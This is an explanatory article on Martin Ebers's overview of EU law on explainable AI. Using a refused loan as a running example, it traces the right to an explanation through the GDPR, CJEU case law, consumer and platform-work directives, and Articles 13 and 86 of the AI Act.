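# Martin Ebers on Regulating Explainable AI in the European Union

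## What did Martin Ebers examine, and what does it mean to explain an AI decision?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to give people reasons for an AI system's outputs, such as why it gave a loan application a low score or marked a scan as suspicious. It is also a legal matter in the European Union, where several laws oblige companies and public bodies to inform people about automated decisions, and lawyers disagree about how far these duties go. Martin Ebers, a German legal scholar who teaches at the University of Tartu in Estonia, surveyed the rules in *Explainable AI in the European Union* (2022), a thirty-page book chapter.

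### Ebers and his chapter

Ebers came to AI from private law, the law that governs dealings between citizens and firms. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2023) lists a 2001 doctorate from the Humboldt University of Berlin, on how life insurers share their surpluses, and a 2016 habilitation there, the postdoctoral qualification that traditionally leads to a German professorship. Also in 2016, he published a German study of more than 1,100 pages on rights, remedies and sanctions in EU private law. This subject is relevant to AI because a duty to explain does little for a bank customer who cannot enforce it.

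Ebers is president of the Robotics & AI Law Society (RAILS), a German association. Örebro University's page *Martin Ebers* lists him as professor of IT law at Tartu, though his own CV says associate professor. In 2019 and 2020 he was a principal investigator in a project on AI and big data run by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency. He has also advised the European Commission and, according to RAILS, legal technology companies.

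The chapter appears in *Law in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Colonna and Greenstein, 2022), a volume of papers from the 35th Nordic Conference on Law and Information Technology, held in Stockholm on 11 and 12 November 2020. Stockholm University describes the conference's theme as how the growing use of AI changes the meaning of legal concepts that lawmakers had not yet adapted to it. The conference had sessions on data protection, transparency, liability and regulation, and the editors kept that division, putting Ebers under transparency. That section also includes chapters by Katja de Vries, on whether explanations can strengthen the position of people subject to algorithmic decisions, and Johan Axhamn, on intellectual property and trade secrets.

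Ebers's text circulated in 2021 under the title "Regulating Explainable AI in the European Union". The printed version of March 2022 dropped the word "Regulating" and has the subtitle "An Overview of the Current Legal Framework(s)". The bracketed plural fits because the EU has no single statute on explanation; the relevant duties are spread across data protection law, consumer law, rules for particular sectors and now the AI Act. Later writers have used the chapter as a guide to an unsettled field. Brand and Nannini (2023), for example, cite it in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* for the ambiguities surrounding explainability as a right.

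The word "current" in the subtitle refers to a time before the AI Act was finished. When the conference met, no draft of the Act existed. The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021, and the Council of the EU, in which the national governments sit, produced a compromise text on 29 November 2021. *Introduction to the De lege Yearbook 2021* (de Vries, 2022) already cites that text. Ebers could therefore take account of the proposal and possibly, before printing, of the compromise text. The Act was still a draft in early 2022, and the final version, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force only in August 2024. It contains an explicit right to an explanation of certain decisions, as Dirutigliano and Baldini point out in their study of that right, which was not in the 2021 proposal.

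An EU regulation, such as the AI Act or the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applicable since May 2018), applies directly in every member state, whereas a directive requires member states to achieve a certain result through their own national laws. Both have numbered paragraphs before their articles, called recitals, which give the lawmakers' reasons and help courts interpret the articles. Part of the dispute over the GDPR arises because recitals create no rights or duties by themselves.

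### Why opacity is a legal problem

Whether a decision is lawful often depends on the reasons for it. A bank may refuse credit because the applicant owes too much, but not because of the applicant's ethnic origin. The letter of refusal can be identical in both cases. Without knowing the reason, neither the applicant nor a court can tell whether the refusal was lawful.

Before he turned to explanation, Ebers (2019) set out the wider problem in *Regulating AI and Robotics*, a chapter that Cambridge University Press published in 2020. He names manipulation, bias, censorship, discrimination, and violations of privacy and property among the harms that algorithmic decisions may cause. He traces the legal difficulty to several characteristics of AI, each of which interferes with a different legal operation. These include complexity, the replacement of causation by correlation, autonomy, and the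 tendency of algorithms to become black boxes.

Complexity makes it hard to locate a fault. A scoring system may combine one company's software with another's data and run on a third's computers, and a customer who suffers a loss has to work out whose contribution caused it. Autonomy also makes it hard to assign responsibility, because a system that learns from data can behave in ways that no programmer wrote down or foresaw, while rules on fault usually depend on what a person knew or should have known.

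Learning systems rely on correlation rather than causation, and this is the characteristic that bears most directly on explanation. If people with some feature have failed to repay more often, the system lowers the score of the next person who has it, whether or not the feature causes missed payments. A December 2025 white paper from SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, concludes that the traditional approach to assessing borrowers might change fundamentally if credit scoring came to rely on correlations among hundreds of interacting variables. Even a perfectly accurate account of such a score could puzzle the customer, because it would list statistical associations where the customer expected reasons. Another danger is that a harmless-looking variable such as a postcode can stand in for one that the law forbids the bank to use.

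The term "black box" covers two situations that call for different remedies. In one, the route from input to output is too complicated for anybody to follow, including the developers. In the other, somebody understands the system but keeps the knowledge secret. Firms can have a legitimate reason for this secrecy. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a text on AI and data protection compliance, gives the example of a pricing model, which a competitor could replicate to benefit from the firm's commercial strategy and technical work at a fraction of the cost. The law can deal with secrecy, since a judge can order a company to hand over a formula, but no order will make a model with millions of parameters readable. The two problems often occur together. For example, a bank that licenses a scoring system may face a secret model that even its vendor cannot fully follow.

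In his 2019 abstract, Ebers declined to offer definitive answers and warned against "rash solutions". He wanted a more precise inventory of the legal and ethical challenges first. An overview of existing rules on explanation fits that aim because it helps establish what the law already requires before new rules are written.

### One refused loan, explained in several ways

Suppose a woman with a yearly income of €28,000 and debts of €12,000 applies to her bank for a loan. The bank's scoring system gives her application too low a score, and the bank refuses. If no person plays a real part in the refusal, it is an automated decision under Article 22 GDPR, which covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Under the AI Act, a system that scores the creditworthiness of individuals is also a high-risk system, which means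 it must meet the strictest requirements short of a ban.

Suppose first that the bank applies a single rule and refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40% of yearly income. The applicant's debts are 12,000 / 28,000, or about 43% of her income, so she is refused. Anyone can read this model and check the result by hand. Specialists call this kind of model intrinsically interpretable, or a "glass box", and real examples include short lists of rules and small decision trees. AI in the legal sense need not be opaque, because the 2021 proposal's definition of AI listed logic-based and statistical approaches alongside machine learning.

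Suppose the bank instead uses a model that weighs several hundred variables. Nobody can read the reason for the refusal off the model, so the bank uses a separate method to produce an explanation afterwards, called a post-hoc explanation. Brand and Nannini name two well-known techniques, LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many slight changes to the applicant's data, records how the score moves and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP divides the gap between her score and the average score among the inputs, so that some points of the shortfall are attributed to her debts and others to, say, the short time she has spent in her job. The output may look just like the explanation from the simple rule, but it is an estimate about the model, and whether such estimates are reliable enough for legal purposes is contested.

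One can also ask for an explanation of the whole model or of one decision. CERRE's *Towards an EU Regulatory Framework for AI Explainability* (2022), the notes of a webinar by a Brussels think tank, calls the first global explainability and the second local, and illustrates the local kind with the question "Why was my loan denied?" In the simple version of the case, the global explanation is the rule that debts above 40% of income lead to a refusal. The local explanation is that this applicant's debts are 43% of her income. It is also useful for her to know that the bank would have accepted her with debts of €11,200, or with an income of €30,000. Researchers call this kind of statement, which shows what would have changed the result, a counterfactual explanation. The bank can give one without disclosing the rest of the model.

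None of these statements shows that the refusal was right. The CERRE notes state that an explanation is not always a justification, a distinction that lawyers in particular have reason to remember. If the bank's system had marked the applicant down for her postcode, an accurate explanation would reveal this, and she would then know what to complain about. The explanation makes it possible to ask whether the bank was entitled to use postcodes, or whether a limit of 40% is sensible, but does not answer those questions.

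Writers also use "interpretability" and "explainability" loosely. Here, interpretability is the extent to which a person can understand a system's output or workings, and explainability is the extent to which someone can give reasons for an output in a form that a particular audience understands. The model with several hundred variables has low interpretability, but it may still have some explainability if a post-hoc method works well on it and someone puts the result into plain language. These definitions are a convention rather than settled law. *Explaining the black box* (2020) found no precise definition of AI explainability in law or ethics, and the 2021 proposal relied on the idea of interpretability without defining it.

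Transparency is a broader concept still. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Get Your Act Together*, compared the draft AI Act with the technical literature and found fundamental differences over what transparency and explainability mean. Computer scientists tend to treat transparency as a property of an algorithm. In EU law the term is wider and can include telling people that an AI system is in use. A bank could therefore publish its scoring formula without informing a customer who cannot read it, or inform her properly without publishing the formula. The Edinburgh group proposed aligning the basic definitions so that engineers can build what a regulation demands. This is sensible, though lawmakers have some reason to keep their terms loose, because a definition tied to one year's methods would soon be out of date.

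### Who needs the explanation

Because explainability depends on an audience, a law that requires an explanation has to specify whom it is for. The AI Act distinguishes between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer, called the "user" in the 2021 proposal, uses the system under their own authority. In the loan case, a software company may be the provider, and the bank is the deployer. The applicant is the affected person, since the bank uses the system's output to make a decision about her. Public authorities and courts check whether the others have followed the law.

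The bank needs an explanation to decide how far to trust a score. Brand and Nannini have a moral argument for this. Following the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard, they hold that a duty binds two people only if each could stand in the other's place and would accept the same reasons there. Unlike a loan officer and an applicant, who can imagine changing places, a machine cannot take part in the exchange. An officer who approves whatever the system recommends, without knowing its grounds, has no reasons of her own to offer and can only tell the customer that "the AI said so". Perhaps not every user needs reasons in every case. Doctors rely on trials when they prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, and a bank could likewise rely on figures showing how often its scores have been right. But the officer cannot tell from these averages whether a particular applicant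 is an exception.

An authority has less use for the reasons behind one refusal. To find out whether a bank's system disadvantages women or migrants, it has to compare many decisions and examine the data and design of the whole model. It therefore needs global explanations and technical documentation, which would not help most customers much. It can also get them more easily. According to *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, both the GDPR and the AI Act contain mechanisms that balance regulators' need for information against a company's need for secrecy, so an inspector may see material that the company would not send to an applicant.

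The applicant wants to know what happened in her own case and whether she can do anything about it. *Explaining the black box* quotes the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission had set up to advise it: "Without such information, a decision cannot be duly contested." This is the main argument for a right to explanation, meaning a person's legal claim to be told how or why an automated system reached a decision about them. If a clerk had swapped two digits and entered her debts as €21,000, a general description of the scoring model would not reveal the mistake, but she would see it if the bank told her that it refused her because she owed €21,000.

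## Does the GDPR give people a right to an explanation?

No article of the GDPR contains the words "right to an explanation". Whether the refused loan applicant can demand one has therefore depended on how lawyers combine Article 22, recital 71, and the identically worded duty to inform in Articles 13, 14 and 15. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, decided that people have this right, but it covers only some decisions. The Court left much of the right's content to national judges.

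### What the regulation provides

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. But Article 22(2) permits such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. A bank that relies on the contract or on consent must offer safeguards under Article 22(3). The applicant must at least be able to have a human step in, give her view and contest the decision, but Article 22(3) does not list an explanation among these safeguards.

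The duty to inform is more promising for the applicant. It requires the controller, the GDPR's term for whoever determines why and how to use personal data, to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, as well as the decision's significance and envisaged consequences. Here the controller is the bank. Under Article 13(2)(f), it must provide this information when it collects data from her, and Article 14(2)(g) imposes the same duty for data it gets from someone else. Under Article 15(1)(h), she can also request the information, including after the bank has rejected her application.

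Recital 71 is the only part of the GDPR that mentions an explanation. Its list of safeguards resembles the one in Article 22(3) but adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". A recital cannot create a right, so the question was whether one of the articles already contained this one.

### General information or reasons for one decision?

On a narrow reading, the GDPR entitles the applicant only to general information about the system. The bank might tell her that it considers income, debts and repayment history, and that debts count most. The drafting history supports this reading. The European Parliament wanted to put the right to an explanation in Article 22, but the final text mentions it only in the recital, so a court that read it into the article would be granting a right that the lawmakers had left out. The timing of the duties also supports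 the narrow reading. Article 13 applies when the bank collects her data, before it has decided anything, so the bank can describe only how its system works in general. Article 15 repeats the wording of Article 13, and the same words in one law should normally have the same meaning.

Article 22 is also an awkward basis for the right. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) describes it as mainly a right to stop the processing unless a human reviews the decision when it is challenged. The paper also notes the paradox that the article's safeguards apply where the right to prevent the processing does not. In *Explaining Opaque AI Decisions, Legally*, Mostowy (2022) traces an obligation to explain how a system works in general to Articles 13 to 15, but this explanation is meant for authorities and auditors.

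Those who favour a broader reading argue from the purpose of the information, which is meaningful only if the applicant can use it. Article 22(3) allows her to contest the decision, and to do that she needs to know its grounds. The list in Article 22(3) also begins with "at least", which leaves room for further safeguards such as the one in the recital. She can also make a request under Article 15 after the decision, when the bank knows exactly what happened. Radtke, in *Right to explanation*, adds that an access request would add nothing if it produced only the abstract description the bank had already sent. In *Österreichische Post*, an earlier case about who had received a person's data, the CJEU similarly contrasted Articles 13 and 14 with the "genuine right of access" in Article 15.

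The drafting history supports the narrow reading, but the broader one better fits the purpose of the right to contest. That purpose was always likely to matter to the CJEU, because the court interprets a provision by its context and objectives as well as its wording.

Ebers wrote his overview while the question was open. The abstract of a talk he gave in May 2021, Umeå University's *In Search of Explainable AI* (2021), takes no position on whether the right exists. It raises the question of what EU law requires in terms of "differential explainability", meaning explanations suited to the audience, the goal and the institutional setting. This approach does not depend on either reading, but it fits the broader one better, since general information does little to help a customer who has been refused. *Automated decision making and Article 22 GDPR*, a chapter by another contributor to *Algorithms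 and Law*, which Ebers edited with Susana Navas Navarro, is more definite. It describes the regime's link between an explanation and the right to challenge a decision as progress.

### When a score is itself a decision

On either reading, the applicant gains little if the decision falls outside Article 22. If a loan officer studies her file and can depart from the score, the decision is not based "solely" on automated processing. The duty to inform applies to automated decisions "at least in those cases", which suggests that a controller might sometimes owe the information in other cases too, but that wording is a weak basis for a claim.

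Under the data protection authorities' guidance, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if a person merely passes on the machine's result, because that is not real human involvement. *Automated decision making and Article 22 GDPR* welcomes this "non-strict" concept. Under the strictest reading of "solely", a bank could avoid Article 22 by having an employee click on "approve" or "refuse".

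Companies might also avoid having to explain a decision by dividing the work between them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict, for example, whether someone will repay a loan. It places each person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes that they will behave as the group has. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

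Under this argument, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ any information about the logic because it had decided nothing, and the lender did not have that information to give her. The CJEU prevented this outcome in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023). It gave "decision" a broad meaning that can include the calculation of a score, and held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused loans in almost all cases when the score was too low.

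The CJEU also read Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it. A credit agency whose scores play this role therefore needs one of the exceptions in Article 22(2). The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided one, and that court had already expressed serious doubts.

The judgment helps applicants whose banks buy credit scores, but "draws strongly" is not a precise test. A bank that almost automatically refuses applicants with negative scores clearly meets it. A bank whose officers overturn a third of negative scores could argue that the score is only one piece of evidence, and the Court set no threshold.

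### The phone contract at €10 a month

The case that settled the main dispute also began with a credit score. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because a credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had concluded from an automated assessment that she could not afford it. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming trade secrecy, but lost in October 2019.

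The agency had sent CK a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score showed very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

CK then tried to have the 2019 judgment enforced. Vienna's city authorities refused because they thought the agency had done enough, although it had supplied nothing new since losing. She went to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which had to determine what the agency must disclose and appointed an expert. The expert said the agency had to give her at least her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data led to the same value. So that she could check this information, the agency would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before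 and after hers.

The CJEU received the Vienna court's questions on 16 March 2022, the month Ebers's chapter appeared in print. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court began with the wording of Article 15(1)(h). The word "meaningful" varies between language versions. The Dutch version stresses that the information is useful and the Romanian that it is relevant, while the English and German can also suggest that it is intelligible. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It took the "logic involved" to cover the procedure and principles by which a system uses personal data to reach a specific result.

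The Court then relied mainly on the purpose of the provision, reasoning that people who do not understand the reasons for a decision cannot make full use of their right to give their view and contest it. It cited recital 71 in support and concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives a person "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced. The right therefore comes from Article 15, which the recital only helped to interpret.

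The Court ruled that the agency cannot meet this duty by providing a complex formula or algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. However complex the process, the agency must describe the procedure and principles that it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data went into the decision. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she must also be able to understand how the system used that data.

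The judges suggested that the agency could do this with a counterfactual explanation, by telling CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. The Vienna court could find that sufficient. The suggestion is for a case of this kind and doesn't guarantee that every counterfactual explanation will be enough. Radtke expects the method to be useful beyond CK's case, but points out that her situation was unusual, because a possibly incorrect high score was followed by a refusal.

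Because of the word "actually", the agency has to explain any difference between its real assessment and the equal weighting described to CK. Even a clear account of a calculation that did not produce the refusal would fail the test.

### Trade secrets

An intelligible explanation can still reveal information that a competitor would want. Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula can easily meet these conditions. Recital 63 of the GDPR states that the right of access to personal data should not harm trade secrets, but that protecting them should not lead a company to refuse all information.

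Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where this would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case and a member state may not fix the outcome in advance. A company that considers information secret must hand it to the competent data protection authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the comparison scores on the Vienna expert's list.

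The company can therefore no longer decide for itself what it may keep secret. But the customer may still not see the formula. Radtke mentions procedures in which the judge examines an algorithm that the other party never receives, so the customer has to trust the court's reading of it. Such a procedure also requires persistence from the customer. When the CJEU ruled, CK had held a final judgment in her favour for more than five years, and the case still had to return to Vienna.

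### What the judgment settles for the loan applicant

According to Radtke, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* settles, at least for now, whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation. The right exists, and it covers the particular result as well as the system in general. The narrow reading's argument from identical wording failed, but its defenders were correct that the recital could not create the right, and the Court agreed with them that people have no automatic claim to the full algorithm.

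In that argument, the Court described the right of access as forming a whole with the duties in Articles 13 and 14, which could suggest that the notices a bank sends beforehand must also become more informative. Radtke instead sees those notices as general and the answer to an access request as specific. This seems more workable, since a bank cannot explain a refusal before it has made one. Radtke also thinks the nature and requirements of the right to contest a decision are still unsettled.

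Suppose the bank in the loan example uses its model with several hundred variables and refuses the applicant automatically. If she makes a request under Article 15, the bank has to tell her which of her data it used and how. It cannot simply send her the code or refuse to explain because the model is too complicated. It might say that her debts were high relative to her income, and how much lower they would have had to be for the bank to accept her. The court did not answer the technical question of whether anyone can produce a reliable statement of this kind from such a model.

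If the bank refused her loan because of a clerk's typing error, she can take the easier route of asking to see her data. The Court pointed out that this right comes from the opening words of Article 15(1), so it applies whether or not the decision was automated. If the score came from an outside agency and the bank almost always follows such scores, she can ask the agency for an explanation. Her position is weakest if a loan officer seriously reviewed the application. She can still see her data, but the GDPR may give her no right to know the officer's reasons or how the score influenced them. A separate right in Article 86 of the AI Act may help her there, and *Déjà vu?* finds that it complements the GDPR.

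### The right in practice, and plans to change Article 22

Workers as well as borrowers have used these provisions. In March 2021 an Amsterdam court ruled on drivers' claims against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, and ordered Ola to explain the logic behind automatic deductions from drivers' pay. The drivers wanted to know about their earnings and their jobs, which suggests that the right is most useful to people who have a continuing relationship with the company and can act together.

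Recent writing accepts the right but doubts that it is enough. Metikoš (2025) counts it among the most important remedies individuals have to contest AI, but the paper's title, *A Procedural Sedative*, implies a criticism. A rejected applicant may receive a clear explanation and still not get the loan. Mike (2026) concludes that explainable AI is legally necessary if disclosures are to help people contest decisions under Article 22(3), but insufficient without institutional safeguards, such as genuine human oversight and data protection impact assessments, in which a controller examines the risks of its processing in advance. This is a good point, because a right to contest is worth little if the employee who hears the complaint has no authority to change the result.

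Loredan (2026) reports in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* that almost all industry leaders doubt whether they are fully prepared to use AI responsibly, largely because so many machine learning systems are opaque. Lawyers have also given engineers little guidance. When State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) began studying what legal experts expect from XAI-generated explanations, in *The explanation dialogues*, they found that little was known about it.

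The law may change before these problems are solved. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a package that amends the GDPR and other digital laws to cut compliance costs for business. The proposal would rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also let a company treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would remove one of the main objections to banks refusing loans automatically.

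The proposed changes to the GDPR are not yet law, and the existing Article 22 continues to apply until the European Parliament and the Council of the EU agree on a text. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations with the Parliament can now begin. Critics see the package as a retreat. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, sums up the Council's position as more AI training and less data protection. On 17 November, the news page *Digitaler Omnibus* still listed the GDPR changes as planned. It also reported a European Trade Union Institute study, which finds that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights.

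## What do consumer law, sector rules and the AI Act add?

The GDPR may leave the loan applicant without an explanation if a loan officer seriously reviewed her file. It also does little for a hotel company that drops down a booking site's search results, because it protects people and their data. Other EU laws cover some of these cases. A few existed when Ebers wrote his overview, while the AI Act, a directive on loans and another on platform work came later.

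### Prices, rankings and trading algorithms

EU consumer law mostly works by making sellers disclose information before a contract, but so far it has required them to disclose little about algorithms. Since May 2022, the Consumer Rights Directive has required online sellers to tell consumers if they use automated decision-making to personalise a price. A shopper who is offered a washing machine at a personalised price of €540 therefore learns that the seller's system set this price for her, but not what her neighbour would pay or which of her data raised the price.

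Online marketplaces must also give consumers general information about the main parameters that determine the order of search results. The Platform-to-Business Regulation, applicable since July 2020, creates a similar duty towards businesses that sell through platforms. A booking site must state in its terms and conditions which main parameters determine how it ranks hotels, and why some count for more than others. Search engines must publish a similar description. Neither has to reveal its algorithm. A hotel can find out that guest ratings matter more than distance from the centre, but not why it fell from third place to thirtieth last week.

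The hotel is entitled to individual reasons only if the platform restricts, suspends or ends its service. The platform must then name the specific facts that led to the decision. In this respect a suspended hotel has a stronger right than a consumer who pays a personalised price, perhaps because losing access to a large platform can ruin a business.

Outsiders can compare such written descriptions with what the law requires, as *An Empirical Study on Compliance with Ranking Transparency in the Software Documentation* (Sovrano, Lognoul and Bacchelli, 2023) did for online platforms in the EU. Such a comparison can reveal vague or missing descriptions, but not whether a platform actually ranks hotels the way it describes. The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would repeal the regulation because newer laws such as the Digital Services Act overlap with it.

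In financial markets, the explanation goes to the supervisor. Under the directive on markets in financial instruments (MiFID II), which has applied since 2018, an investment firm that trades by algorithm must notify its national authority. The authority can then demand a description of the firm's strategies, the limits it sets for the system and details of its testing. Other traders receive none of this, which makes sense because they could use it to trade against the firm. This is an example of what Ebers called "differential explainability" in his talk for Umeå University, since the supervisor needs to know whether an algorithm could disrupt the market and has little interest in why it bought a particular share.

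### New rights for borrowers and platform workers

For the loan applicant, the most useful of these laws is the new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026. Under the old 2008 directive, a bank that refused her a loan because of an entry in a credit database had to tell her the result of its search and which database it had used. She could check the entry, but the directive gave her no right to know how the bank had weighed it.

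Article 18 of the new directive gives her a right to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the creditworthiness assessment. The bank must explain the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. She can also give her view and ask the bank to review the assessment and its decision. The right exists whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, so a bank cannot avoid it by having a loan officer make the final decision. The directive does not cover mortgages or most loans above €100,000.

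The Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) goes further. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers people who find work through platforms such as ride-hailing apps, including the self-employed. They can demand an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and the platform must provide a contact person to discuss the facts and reasons with them. The directive also sets deadlines, which the drivers who sued Uber and Ola in Amsterdam did not have. If a platform suspends a driver's account or refuses to pay for a job, it must give written reasons without being asked, no later than the day the decision takes effect. A driver who asks for a review must get a reasoned reply within two weeks.

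Both directives tie the explanation to an already regulated relationship, so lawmakers could specify who must give it and how quickly. Neither directive helps people outside these sectors, such as a student whom a university rejects with the help of software. A general law on AI could have closed this gap from the start, but the Commission's 2021 proposal did not.

### The RAILS criticism of the 2021 proposal

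Article 13 of the proposal required providers to design high-risk systems so that their operation was "sufficiently transparent to enable users to interpret the system's output". The "user" here was the bank. In October 2021, five members of RAILS (Ebers, Hoch, Frank Rosenkranz, Hannah Ruschemeier and Björn Steinrötter) published a critical assessment of the draft, *The European Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*. They called the proposal a step in the right direction but found Article 13 too general to be of much use. They cite Ebers's chapter, *Explainable AI in the European Union*, for this criticism and for the meaning of the various terms.

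They objected first that the proposal left "interpretability" undefined and its relation to explainability unclear. All the policy documents leading up to the draft had focused on explainability, but the draft mentioned only interpretability. The intended audience also changed. The Commission's own expert group, quoted in *Explaining the black box*, wanted decisions to be explainable, as far as possible, to "those directly and indirectly affected", whereas Article 13 required only that the user be able to interpret the output. Suppose a software company explains in its manual for a bank that a score below 400 means a high risk of default. The loan officer can use the manual to interpret a score of 380, so the company has arguably done what Article 13 required, but neither the officer nor the applicant knows why the score is 380.

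Under the proposal, the provider would also have decided how to make its system interpretable. Providers of most high-risk systems outside regulated products would have checked their own compliance, and only a few systems, such as certain biometric ones, would have needed an outside assessor. An authority could have asked a provider to show that it had complied with Article 13, but Ebers and colleagues pointed out that authorities would have had no precise requirements against which to judge the answer.

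They wanted the Commission to consider independent checks for at least some high-risk systems. But their example of a failed safety regime, 400,000 defective breast implants, gives this proposal little support, because they say an outside assessor, TÜV Rheinland, had certified the implants as safe. An external check of explanations could fail too, especially if the assessor has no clear standard to apply.

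The vague wording is partly defensible, because Article 13 had to cover exam marking and border control as well as credit scoring, and no single technique suits all of them. The omission of the people affected is harder to defend. Under the proposed Act, neither the provider nor the user owed the applicant any transparency about an AI-based decision, and she could not complain to the supervisory authorities or sue. The five authors called the lack of individual rights "arguably one of the most crucial points" and recommended a duty to explain AI-based predictions and decisions to affected persons.

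They acknowledged that this omission might fit the proposal's product safety approach. Product safety law sets requirements that manufacturers must meet before they sell a product such as a toaster, and leaves the buyer's claims to other laws. But the person a scoring system can harm usually neither bought it nor uses it. An applicant who is scored has no contract with the software company and may not know that the company exists.

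Their demand for openness had limits. The proposal would have let authorities see a high-risk system's source code on a reasoned request, which the authors considered problematic because trade secret law may protect the code. They preferred to let the authorities test the system thoroughly. For explanations this makes sense, because an inspector may learn more from running a scoring system on thousands of invented applicants than from reading its code.

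The adopted Article 13 addresses part of the criticism. The provider's instructions must now describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output. This brings explainability back into the text, but the Act still does not define it. The words "where applicable" suggest that a provider may sell a high-risk system without such capabilities.

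### Who decides how much transparency is enough?

The proposal left the details of Article 13 to harmonised standards. These are technical specifications that the European standards organisations CEN, CENELEC and ETSI write at the Commission's request. Following them is voluntary, but if a provider does so, its system is presumed to comply with the law. If a standard on transparency accepted a manual like the one in the example above, an authority would have to start by assuming that the manual was sufficient.

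In *Standardizing Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers argues that these private bodies would in effect be making law. Member states must accept systems that meet the standards and could face infringement proceedings for imposing extra requirements on them. The European Parliament can object to a standard but has no binding veto. Consumer groups can comment on drafts but cannot vote, and taking part generally involves a fee and can take years of work. The CJEU has accepted that it may interpret harmonised standards, but Ebers thought the court unlikely to review their substance and strike them down.

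Ebers does not want to exclude engineers, who know more than members of parliament about how to test an explanation. He proposes that the legislature settle the basic ethical and legal questions, after which standards could specify the obligations for particular applications. The RAILS paper includes among these questions what type and degree of transparency AI systems should have and how companies should explain decisions comprehensibly. The two tasks are difficult to separate. Measuring how often a post-hoc explanation misdescribes a model is technical work, but a standards committee that wrote a 5% tolerance into its test would also be deciding the political question of whether it is acceptable to mislead one rejected applicant in twenty.

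The adopted Act kept the system of harmonised standards. In *Public.Resource.Org* (March 2024), the CJEU addressed one of Ebers's complaints, about access to these standards. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and found an overriding public interest in disclosing those at issue. The judgment supports his view that the standards are more than private documents, but it does not give consumer groups a vote on their content.

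Ebers was also right to doubt that the standards would be ready on schedule. The Commission had assumed that a large set of them could be available within three or four years, by 2024 or 2025. In July 2026, the European Union cited their delay as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026).

### The right to an explanation in Article 86

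Article 86 of the adopted Act contains much of what Ebers and his RAILS colleagues had asked for. The deployer owes the explanation, so a loan applicant turns to the bank and not to the company that built its scoring system. The right covers decisions that the deployer bases on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which includes systems for recruitment, school admissions, public benefits, credit scoring and some law enforcement tasks. The list now also includes the pricing of life and health insurance. Insurance premiums were among the uses that Ebers and his colleagues had criticised the proposal for leaving out. Article 86 excludes listed systems that help run critical infrastructure such as power grids.

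A person can demand that the deployer explain, clearly and meaningfully, what part the AI system played in reaching the decision and what its "main elements" were. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

For example, a woman applies for a job at a company that uses software to rank applicants. A recruiter reads every application, looks at the ranking and rejects her. Article 22 GDPR probably does not apply because the recruiter made a real decision. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, the company would have to tell her that software ranked her, how the recruiter used the ranking and the main reasons for the rejection, such as a missing qualification.

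The best reason to think that Article 86 fills the gap is that it also covers decisions in which a human takes part. Douglas (2025) explains in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR* that these systems may fully replace human decision-making or only support it. A right limited to full replacement would miss many of the decisions that matter to people. Unlike the 2021 proposal, the Act also allows anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement to complain to a market surveillance authority, and Article 110 lets consumer organisations bring collective actions.

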